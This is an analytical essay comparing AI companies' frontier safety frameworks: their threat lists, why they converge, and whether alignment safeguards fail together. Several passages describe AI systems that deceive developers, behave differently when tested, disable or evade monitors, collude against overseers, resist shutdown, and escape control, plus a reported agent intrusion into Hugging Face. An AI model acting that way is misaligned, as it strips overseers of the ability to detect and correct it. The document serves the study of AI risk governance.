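All three frameworks also let the labs consider their competitors' behaviour. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if other available models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but must publish an analysis of its competitors. If the argument is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

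Each rule is reasonable, since a safeguard at one lab achieves little if a malicious person can use a rival's unprotected model instead. But together the rules give each lab a reason to weaken its safeguards when another lab's are weak. The labs' failures could then become correlated even if their leaders had no books, teachers or donors in common.

### What twelve companies cover

METR's December 2025 comparison helps show which threats are particular to the three labs and which appear almost everywhere. It used older versions of two of the frameworks, Anthropic's 2.2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0. Grouping the threats it lists for each company gives these totals:

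| Threat | Companies out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattack, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment, self-replication or advanced autonomy | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

The two most common threats also appear in the frameworks of companies far outside the labs' social circle, such as the Emirati company G42 and the chipmaker Nvidia. The overlap between these companies' frameworks and the labs' is therefore little evidence of who learned from whom.

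Automated AI research is a more distinctive threat for a framework to cover. The six companies that cover it are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Meta omits it, as we would expect if shared lineage shaped the frameworks, but xAI omits it too, even though its founder has old ties to both DeepMind and OpenAI.

Only Nvidia and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, list unlawful discrimination. Cohere also lists child sexual exploitation and insecure computer code, but not biological weapons. METR observes that both companies emphasise risks in particular uses of AI rather than catastrophes. Companies with different priorities therefore produced different lists, and researchers in the rival tradition of AI ethics would recognise some of the items. The differences could reflect the companies' intellectual origins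 or their customers. For example, a bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants has more reason to worry about a discrimination lawsuit than about a pandemic.

The policies also differ in what they require once a company has listed a threat. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Unlike most of the others, xAI's and Magic's policies rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores.

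### Looking for threats nobody has listed

To find a threat that every company has missed, a company needs a way to search beyond the existing lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the same twelve companies' frameworks and checked whether the companies had committed to such a method. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

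The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers supplied quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check their judgement.

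Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

If the twelve frameworks were identical, that combined score would be no higher than the median. The large gap means that the companies have different strengths and could learn from each other. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion also favors the scores that raters gave most generously.

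The companies were uniformly weak at searching for new threats. Nine of the twelve each tracked two to four risk domains. None scored above 10% on having a process for finding others, and most scored near zero. An example of such a process is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without working from a list.

This finding bears most directly on blind spots of all those in the study. Clearer thresholds and better audits for known threats will not reveal a blind spot. None of the companies could have fixed the problem by copying a rival, because even the best of them had committed to very little.

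The newer frameworks give only slightly more detail about how labs choose which threats to assess and look for new ones. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for other risk domains, drawing on its internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports how it decided which threats to assess. This would help outsiders challenge the choice, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for other threats. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and may consult academics, industry bodies and governments. Shared training among experts could do the most damage at this stage, because a search that relies mainly on a lab's own experts is likely to find what they have learned to look for.

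Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, so a lab that searches widely for new threats but doesn't say so would still get a low score. They checked whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and the scoring involved judgement. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so the raters had a stake in one of the results.

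The low scores also don't fit the simplest version of the lineage argument well, because companies with few ties to the AI safety community scored just as badly on this point. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores in general may be natural in such a young field. Another possibility is that these companies inherited the gap by adopting the same kind of document as the labs, with its fixed list of dangerous capabilities.

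### Three categories out of twenty-four

The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers more than 1,600 risks from published research and sorts them into 24 categories, from toxic content to environmental harm. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's framework prioritizes evaluating only three of these categories.

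This sounds worse than it is, partly because of how the repository divides risks. It puts biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so two of OpenAI's three tracked areas count as one. Coggins and colleagues also found that OpenAI's framework calls for research on three further categories, including AI systems that pursue their own goals, which leaves 18. One of the 18 is attacks on AI systems themselves, which counted as omitted because the comparison was about which risks OpenAI evaluates. The framework does require security controls for any model that reaches a high level on a tracked threat.

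Many of the 18 belong outside these frameworks. OpenAI says it studies bias and emotional well-being in its products and investigates influence operations, all outside the Preparedness Framework. Other harms, such as toxic content or the leak of someone's personal data, will rarely kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave them to other policies if those policies work.

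A few categories, including the centralisation of power, rising inequality, the loss of human agency and environmental harm, are harder to dismiss. They could cause damage severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold, but the framework's other criteria exclude them. The damage would probably take years, and it is hard to measure by testing a model before release. Critics can dispute those criteria because OpenAI published them, but the criteria don't show whether anyone at the company considered each threat on a list like the repository's.

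Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Safeguards against even the tracked threats may therefore depend on one person's judgement. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI's framework doesn't "demand" the evaluation of any risk, partly because it is only a PDF file. This conclusion is less useful, because by that standard no company's written policy could demand anything.

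### One omission in detail: concentration of power

None of the three frameworks has a separate category for the centralisation of power, in which a lab's own leaders, or a government that controls the lab, use AI to gain power that voters, courts and competitors can no longer check. This threat is a useful test of the frameworks because the lab itself could be the threat. In most threat models, the lab protects its model from terrorists and thieves, or protects people from the model.

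**Anthropic** comes closest. Its policy gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one reason to worry about automated research. For models that can do such research, it recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders, with controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on each risk report.

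Anthropic has clearly thought of the threat, so the gap in its coverage is deliberate. The gap is still large, because the controls apply only once AI can do the work of large research teams. A government might use much weaker models to watch its opponents, and a company might gain excessive influence because too many institutions came to depend on it.

**OpenAI** includes AI-enabled concentration of power in neither its tracked nor its research categories. The threat may meet some of the company's criteria, since AI could plausibly concentrate power and the result might be irreversible. But it would probably not meet others, because there is no obvious test for it, a takeover need not kill anyone, and people seized power long before AI existed.

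OpenAI's leaders have at least considered the danger. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". That was 19 months after the framework came out, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had the threat in mind when drafting it. OpenAI also can't create competition when needed, and competition would do little to restrain a company that had pulled far ahead. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers one part of the threat, the use of AI to interfere in elections or undermine democratic processes. The omission is best classified as a choice of scope, with that part handled under another policy.

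**Google DeepMind** is the hardest to classify. In its framework, the company says that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls are enough to deal with insiders who might misuse a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and it handles that part of the threat under another policy. But such controls, which protect a company from its employees, offer little protection if its leaders misuse the model.

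The framework also mentions "structural risks" as a way automated AI research could cause severe harm. The term usually refers to harm from AI changing relations between people, companies or states, which could include a dangerous concentration of power. This makes a complete blind spot unlikely, but the wording is too general to show that Google DeepMind considered this particular threat and decided to leave it out.

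Shared intellectual origins are a weak explanation for the omission of concentration of power. People in the AI safety community have discussed the threat for years, and Nora Belrose told McLean that extreme, permanent inequality was more likely than an AI takeover. If the labs' staff had carried the community's worries into the frameworks, this threat should have been more prominent in them. Self-interest explains the omission more easily, because to cover the threat fully, a lab would have to treat its own leaders as possible culprits and give someone else the power to stop them.

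## Why the frameworks resemble one another

A lab has an obvious interest in leaving its own leaders off a list of threats. It is less obvious why nearly every company lists biological weapons and cyberattacks, and why some add AI that escapes human control. One could test the lineage explanation by looking at companies and governments with other intellectual origins, or by following a single threat over time to see what changed just before each company added or dropped it.

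### Companies outside the labs' circle

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). Meta considered these the most urgent dangers and did not want to spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". The framework left out loss of control, which fits LeCun's public dismissal of such fears.

Fourteen months later, Meta added loss of control to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), which covers two ways this could happen. Meta might become unable to judge a model before release, because AI research moves too fast or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might also become unable to watch a model at work, because the model disables or evades its monitors. Meta now assumes that if people lost control of an AI system, a catastrophe would eventually follow.

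Between the two versions of Meta's framework, AI agents became much more capable and a California law on catastrophic AI risk took effect. LeCun also left Meta, and Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, took charge of its AI work and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of the new framework's tests, the honesty benchmark MASK, came from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Meta's change of mind could therefore reflect new evidence, the new law or ideas from new employees.

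Meta's framework also includes threats that the three labs don't list separately. One is fraud on a huge scale, in which AI runs thousands of fake accounts, grooms victims and launders the money, a natural worry for the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Another threat, which Meta is still researching, is AI that directs swarms of drones to injure people or destroy infrastructure. These additions are some evidence that companies in different businesses notice different dangers.

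Amazon's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon worries about automated research mainly because such research could speed up the development of weapons and hacking tools, and the framework has no threshold for AI that acts against its operators. But Amazon is a weak example of an outsider, because it thanks METR for feedback on the framework and is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

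Nvidia lists manipulation but has no category for loss of control. The clearest dissenter is the Canadian company Cohere. Its framework sets no thresholds for dangers such as autonomy, self-replication and help with biological weapons, because Cohere thought that research on these dangers used immature methods and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen (Cohere, 2025). It said that studies of biological risk, for example, looked at access to information but not at the other steps needed to make a weapon, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere preferred to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and wrote in a post about the framework that "We are not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025).

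One of Cohere's examples is a model that summarises job applicants' CVs in a way that leads to discrimination, a harm it rates as high in both likelihood and severity. It gives a low likelihood to someone using its models to write malware, because its business customers control how their staff use the models. Cohere thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work on the social effects of technology, for reviewing the framework. Amazon's and Cohere's lists each resemble the concerns of the groups they consulted, though companies may also consult groups that already share their concerns.

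Cohere's criticism of the research was reasonable in early 2025, but its doubts about autonomy have become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cohere also considers a new model safe to launch if tests show no significant decline from the previous one, so a model that had become much better at designing viruses could pass. Even so, Cohere had access to the same public research as Anthropic and drew up a very different list, which shows that companies could reach different conclusions from the evidence available at the time.

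### Two Chinese frameworks

China should provide a stronger test, because its government and companies have different laws, customers and intellectual traditions. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. China's cyber emergency centre led the drafting, with research institutes and companies. The document is guidance for the whole country, so it covers far more than a lab's framework, including biased algorithms, fake content, job disruption and emotional dependence on chatbots.

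It also covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The first version, from September 2024, contained a similar warning. If officials in Beijing reached this view independently, that would be good evidence that concern about loss of control is not just a product of Californian forums.

The Chinese government probably did not develop its first framework in isolation. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers. The framework came out six months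 later. This order of events does not prove that the meeting influenced the framework, but the two lists may not be independent.

The other Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, has closer ties to the West. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published it in July 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks that developers should not accept. The laboratory has tested models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

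This list is much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers than Cohere's is, even though Cohere is a Western company and two of its founders had worked at Google. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, was previously a policy affiliate of GovAI, the governance research group that began at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Contact with the safety community predicts this list better than nationality does. That favours the lineage explanation, but it also means the comparison is not a good test of whether common evidence leads developers to similar frameworks. A Chinese developer that had no such contacts and still prepared for scheming and self-replication would be much more informative.

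### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google took it up

OpenAI (2023) divided persuasion into four levels in its first framework. At the lowest level, a model was about as convincing as a low-quality article. At "medium", it matched an ordinary opinion piece or a conversation with a random person, and at "high", it matched someone who could change opinion across a whole country. A "critical" model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, while a model could do it at almost no cost. The company would release only models it rated "medium" or lower after applying safeguards.

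OpenAI seems to have decided independently to include persuasion as a risk category, perhaps because it ran the most widely used chatbot and many countries were about to hold elections. Shared lineage and imitation don't explain the choice well. METR had not used persuasion as a main example in its proposal, and Anthropic's policy, the only one OpenAI could have copied, had no such category. Mowshowitz considered persuasion one of the best parts of OpenAI's framework and regretted that other labs' frameworks lacked it.

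When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it said that persuasion did not meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, but it did not say how persuasion fared on each criterion. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and it was supporting bills in Florida and California on recording the origin of AI-generated content. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

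Those criteria came partly from outside the labs' circle. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework, then ten weeks old, helped inform them. Four of OpenAI's five criteria closely match Meta's, and OpenAI added the fifth, that the threat must be measurable. A lab with deep roots in the safety community narrowed its list with help from a company that had just left out that community's central worry. This is strong evidence of imitation, but the lineage explanation predicts influence in the opposite direction.

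Commercial pressure may also help explain the resemblance. Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, so under the 2023 rules a rating one level higher could have blocked a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared a pattern of companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them.

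There are reasons to doubt that this was the main motive. OpenAI had also rated models "medium" for biological threats but kept that category. The new framework allowed the company to release models at the "High" level if they had adequate safeguards, so it did not need to delete persuasion to keep releasing models. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI gave Goldman and Kahn a less suspicious explanation, that persuasion is a vaguer danger than a weapons attack and is hard to test before release.

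Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and said this put into practice the company's earlier research on how AI manipulates people. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Google DeepMind therefore thought pre-release testing was worth attempting, even though it was difficult.

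The timing also suggests that law influenced the decision. The European Union had finished its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that July. The Code lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk that companies must assess, and Google had agreed to follow it. Google DeepMind was already researching manipulation in 2024, so the law did not create its interest in the subject. But the company turned that research into a threshold only after the Code appeared, and used the Code's term. Imitation of OpenAI cannot explain the decision, since OpenAI had just dropped the category.

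OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when its Frontier Governance Framework defined harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which closely follows the Code's wording. Of all the explanations, law fits this step best. It made OpenAI list manipulation, but it did not change the company's view of how to deal with it, since the framework sets no capability levels for it.

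### How governments set a common list

Governments had influenced the list before any lab published a framework. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability and self-replication, as well as bias and discrimination. OpenAI described its first framework as one way of meeting those commitments. Although the companies had helped negotiate them, the commitments gave Amazon and Meta an early reason to consider the same threats as the labs.

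The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 did more to spread the framework format than to spread a common list of risks. Each company could choose which risks to cover and had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish. Just before the Paris summit, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted a rush of new frameworks from companies that wanted to appear to meet the deadline. By March 2025, METR could list twelve frameworks. Meta, Amazon and Cohere all linked theirs to the Seoul commitments, but each chose a different list of risks.

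Later rules were more specific. The European Code requires every company that follows its safety chapter and has a sufficiently powerful model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Cohere rejected thresholds for autonomy a few months before signing the Code, but as a signatory it would have to assess loss of control if it built a model that powerful.

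California's SB 53 works through a definition. It requires large developers to address "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
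- evading the control of its developer or user

California's list, unlike the European Code's, omits manipulation, which makes it possible to see which law affected which document. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California, published in December 2025, covered weapons, cyberattack, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation. OpenAI wrote its framework for both California and the EU and included manipulation. Meta refused to sign the European Code, and its 2026 framework has no manipulation category.

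The companies' wording also shows the influence of regulation. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, a phrase taken directly from California's SB 53. Meta describes its drone scenario as one with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which also comes from SB 53, and uses the law's measure of computing power to decide which models count as frontier AI. Its promise to reassess its framework closely follows the wording of the European Code, which it refused to sign. Lawyers clearly influenced how Meta wrote about loss of control, though the company may well have come to believe that the risk is serious.

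The laws determine which risk categories the frameworks list more than what each category contains. OpenAI's middle and top levels for cyberattack in the Frontier Governance Framework largely repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of its older Preparedness Framework, as do its levels for biological weapons. AI self-improvement, which has its own category in the older document, now comes under loss of control. Two companies can therefore list the same categories because of the law and still disagree about when a model becomes dangerous.

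A fixed list could make blind spots worse if companies treated it as complete. To prevent this, the Code also requires companies to look for other risks, a kind of search that the twelve frameworks lacked. OpenAI says it has "structured processes" for identifying risks, but the categories in its Frontier Governance Framework are exactly the four that the Code requires. The company may have found nothing else severe enough to include, or its staff may have stopped looking once they had satisfied the law.

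### Who advised the lawmakers

Law and lineage are not fully separate explanations if people from the safety community helped write these rules. Independent experts drafted the European Code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer who is now one of the best-known voices on catastrophic AI risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament with no background in the safety community, chaired the group on how companies should manage risk, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair.

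Earlier drafts of the Code are good evidence that the safety community did not simply dictate its list of risks. The first draft, in November 2024, named six risks, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research, but the drafters had dropped both from the compulsory list by the final version. Discrimination is a central concern of AI ethics, but automated research is one of the threats most distinctive of the labs. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected when a later draft made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. Companies had lobbied for lighter rules, so the shorter list may reflect their influence as much as anyone's beliefs.

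In California, the connections were more direct. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, whose sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. One of SB 53's sponsors was the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had led the FTX Future Fund and worked at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Wiener also drew on a report that the governor had commissioned from a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. All three came from outside the safety community.

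Sponsorship does not show who chose each item, and legislators had their own reasons to worry about weapons and cyberattacks. But loss of control would probably have been much less prominent in these laws if researchers had not been writing about it for years. Once it was in the law, companies with no ties to those researchers had to deal with it. Even if nobody at a company has read Bostrom, intellectual lineage can widen or narrow the company's list of risks through the law.

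### Copying when nobody knows what works

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other powerful bodies, which can push organisations to conform. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure how to reach their goals to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure arises because people with the same education and professional networks tend to see the same practices as normal. The lineage explanation is a case of normative pressure. The paper adds that these pressures often mix in practice, and that organisations can become more alike without becoming better at their work.

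AI companies are tempted to copy one another's safety frameworks because nobody can yet show that a framework prevents catastrophes. A company that has to publish one can defend itself more easily if its framework looks like everyone else's. Companies can also copy METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain sample written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the European Code and partly on METR's own comparison of existing policies. The sample builds on an idea that METR proposed in 2023, which the labs adopted and European rules later included.

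Companies also meet in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon says it uses the forum to share findings and adopt other companies' recommendations. OpenAI consults the forum when deciding which risks to cover. OpenAI notes in another footnote to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

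Imitation explains the structure of these frameworks better than their contents. Most have thresholds, tests and safeguards, but Cohere and Nvidia used theirs to address discrimination. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not add a persuasion category while OpenAI had one. If labs copied one another automatically, at least one of the two would probably have done so in 2024.

### Tests that fit a release schedule

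Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to prefer threats they can test quickly. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and so needs "scalable" automated tests. It supplements these with slower expert studies when necessary. Meta first tests for cyberattack risk with simple hacking exercises. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower and does not have to run harder tests.

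This approach is hard to apply to manipulation. Researchers have to recruit people, have them talk to a model, and check whether their beliefs or behaviour changed, perhaps weeks later. They also need to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation, since the same skill can help someone give up a conspiracy theory. A company that releases a new model every few weeks can't easily wait for such a study each time. This could explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, although it never gave this as a reason.

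But companies do pay for some slow tests. Studies of biological risk can involve experts and laboratory work, and Google DeepMind pays for manipulation studies with human participants. The safeguards that result from the biological studies sometimes block legitimate biologists. Cost may affect how often a company tests for a threat without determining whether it takes the threat seriously.

Commercial pressure may be easier to see in what companies do after a model crosses a threshold. In 2026 Meta changed the label for its highest level of risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for the next level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The policy changed less than the labels did, because the earlier framework also let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk enough. Meta also made it easier for a model to count as high-risk, since the model now only has to be a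 material factor in a catastrophe rather than provide significant uplift towards one.

### Predictions and observations

The explanations make different predictions, though several can be true of the same company:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lineage | Labs with common roots list the same unusual threats, and outsiders leave them out | Cohere and Nvidia left out loss of control, as did Meta until 2026, but Naver included it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about manipulation in 2025. |
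| Common evidence | Companies and countries with different roots list the same threats and revise their lists as evidence arrives | Most companies and both Chinese frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere rejected thresholds for biological risk and autonomy despite having access to the same research. |
| Common law | Lists change soon after new rules and use their wording | OpenAI's and Meta's 2026 documents fit closely. The laws came too late to explain the labs' first frameworks. |
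| Imitation | Companies borrow from rivals, including those with different roots | The format spread widely, and OpenAI borrowed criteria from Meta. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind copied OpenAI's persuasion category while it existed. |
| Commercial pressure | Companies drop threats that are expensive to test or could delay releases | OpenAI dropped persuasion as its models approached the limit, but Google DeepMind added manipulation and paid for studies with human participants. |

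## Whether the labs' technical safeguards would fail together

Companies whose frameworks list different threats may still use the same methods to keep their models safe. If those methods fail under the same conditions, the differences between the frameworks will offer little protection.

### Ten safeguards or one

No known safeguard is reliable enough to use alone, so the labs practise defence in depth, stacking several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. OpenAI lists this among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind relies on it against misuse. Safety engineers often compare the safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

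*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), by Dung and Mai, two researchers at German universities, examines how far safeguards would fail together. They imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. A lab would then be better off with a single safeguard that failed 1% of the time.

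Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. Suppose a lab already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. If it adds another that also fails 10% of the time, and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they will fail together 5.5% of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20% of the time but independently of the first, they will fail together only 2% of the time.

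### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to behave well:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another AI model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
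- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a system explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in the world.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the results, and repeats the process.

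They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers don't use it.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in its development, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another work together against their overseers.
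- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In this version of their table, "yes" means that the technique is exposed to the failure mode:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
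|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

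Training on human feedback is exposed to five failure modes. Weak-to-strong generalisation and training on AI feedback are exposed to the same five and also to collusion. A lab that used all three techniques would therefore have no dependable protection against any of the five.

The techniques could fail for slightly different reasons. People can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own abilities. An AI rater might keep up for longer, but it may be too weak to judge the next generation of models if they are suddenly much more capable.

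Debate and representation engineering have different weaknesses. Debate may expose a deceptive model because its opponent benefits from pointing out its lies, while representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception but to few of the other conditions. Together they would cover every condition in the table except generalisation. The combination is therefore attractive in theory, but Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained through debate.

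### Testing the analysis

The table records the judgements of two people, who call their analysis "highly exploratory". A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so minor and fatal weaknesses count the same. Cost is a different kind of condition from the other six because high cost keeps a lab from ever using a safeguard, whereas the others can defeat one already in use.

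Knowing that two safeguards share a failure mode also isn't enough to determine how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose two safeguards can fail only when some condition holds, and fail independently of each other when it does. If the condition holds 20% of the time and each safeguard fails in half of those cases, each fails 10% of the time overall and both fail together 5% of the time, a correlation of about 0.44. If the condition holds 80% of the time and each safeguard fails in an eighth of those cases, each still fails 10% of the time, but both fail together only 1.25% of the time. The correlation is then about 0.03, yet this pair would look identical to the first in the table.

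Dung and Mai's table is also inconsistent with their text. In the table, iterated amplification is not exposed to deception or collusion, but in the text they argue that AI systems working on different parts of a task could deceive people or collude. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two, which would undermine their claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest. They also call Scientist AI's exposure to rapid progress unclear in the table but a failure mode in the text. The conference version, published in July 2026, contains the same inconsistencies. Neither inconsistency affects the result for the three techniques that fit most easily into current training.

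Dung and Mai left out testing, monitoring and controls on how a company releases a model, all of which could stop harm that training failed to prevent. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a widely used form of monitoring, in which one AI system reviews another's work, is becoming less dependable.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Dung and Mai, but other researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter because labs increasingly use AI models to evaluate and monitor other models.

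One of these studies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), gave 568 forecasting questions to models from the three labs (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The models' correlation was about the same after the researchers removed questions that the models might have seen in training, so leaked answers don't explain the result.

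Larger panels of AI judges help much less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on everyday inference and found that together they were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the test. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one test and clearly better on the other two.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Perhaps strong models get the easy questions right and fail on the same hard ones, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures would suggest. Overlapping training data could also lead models to make the same errors.

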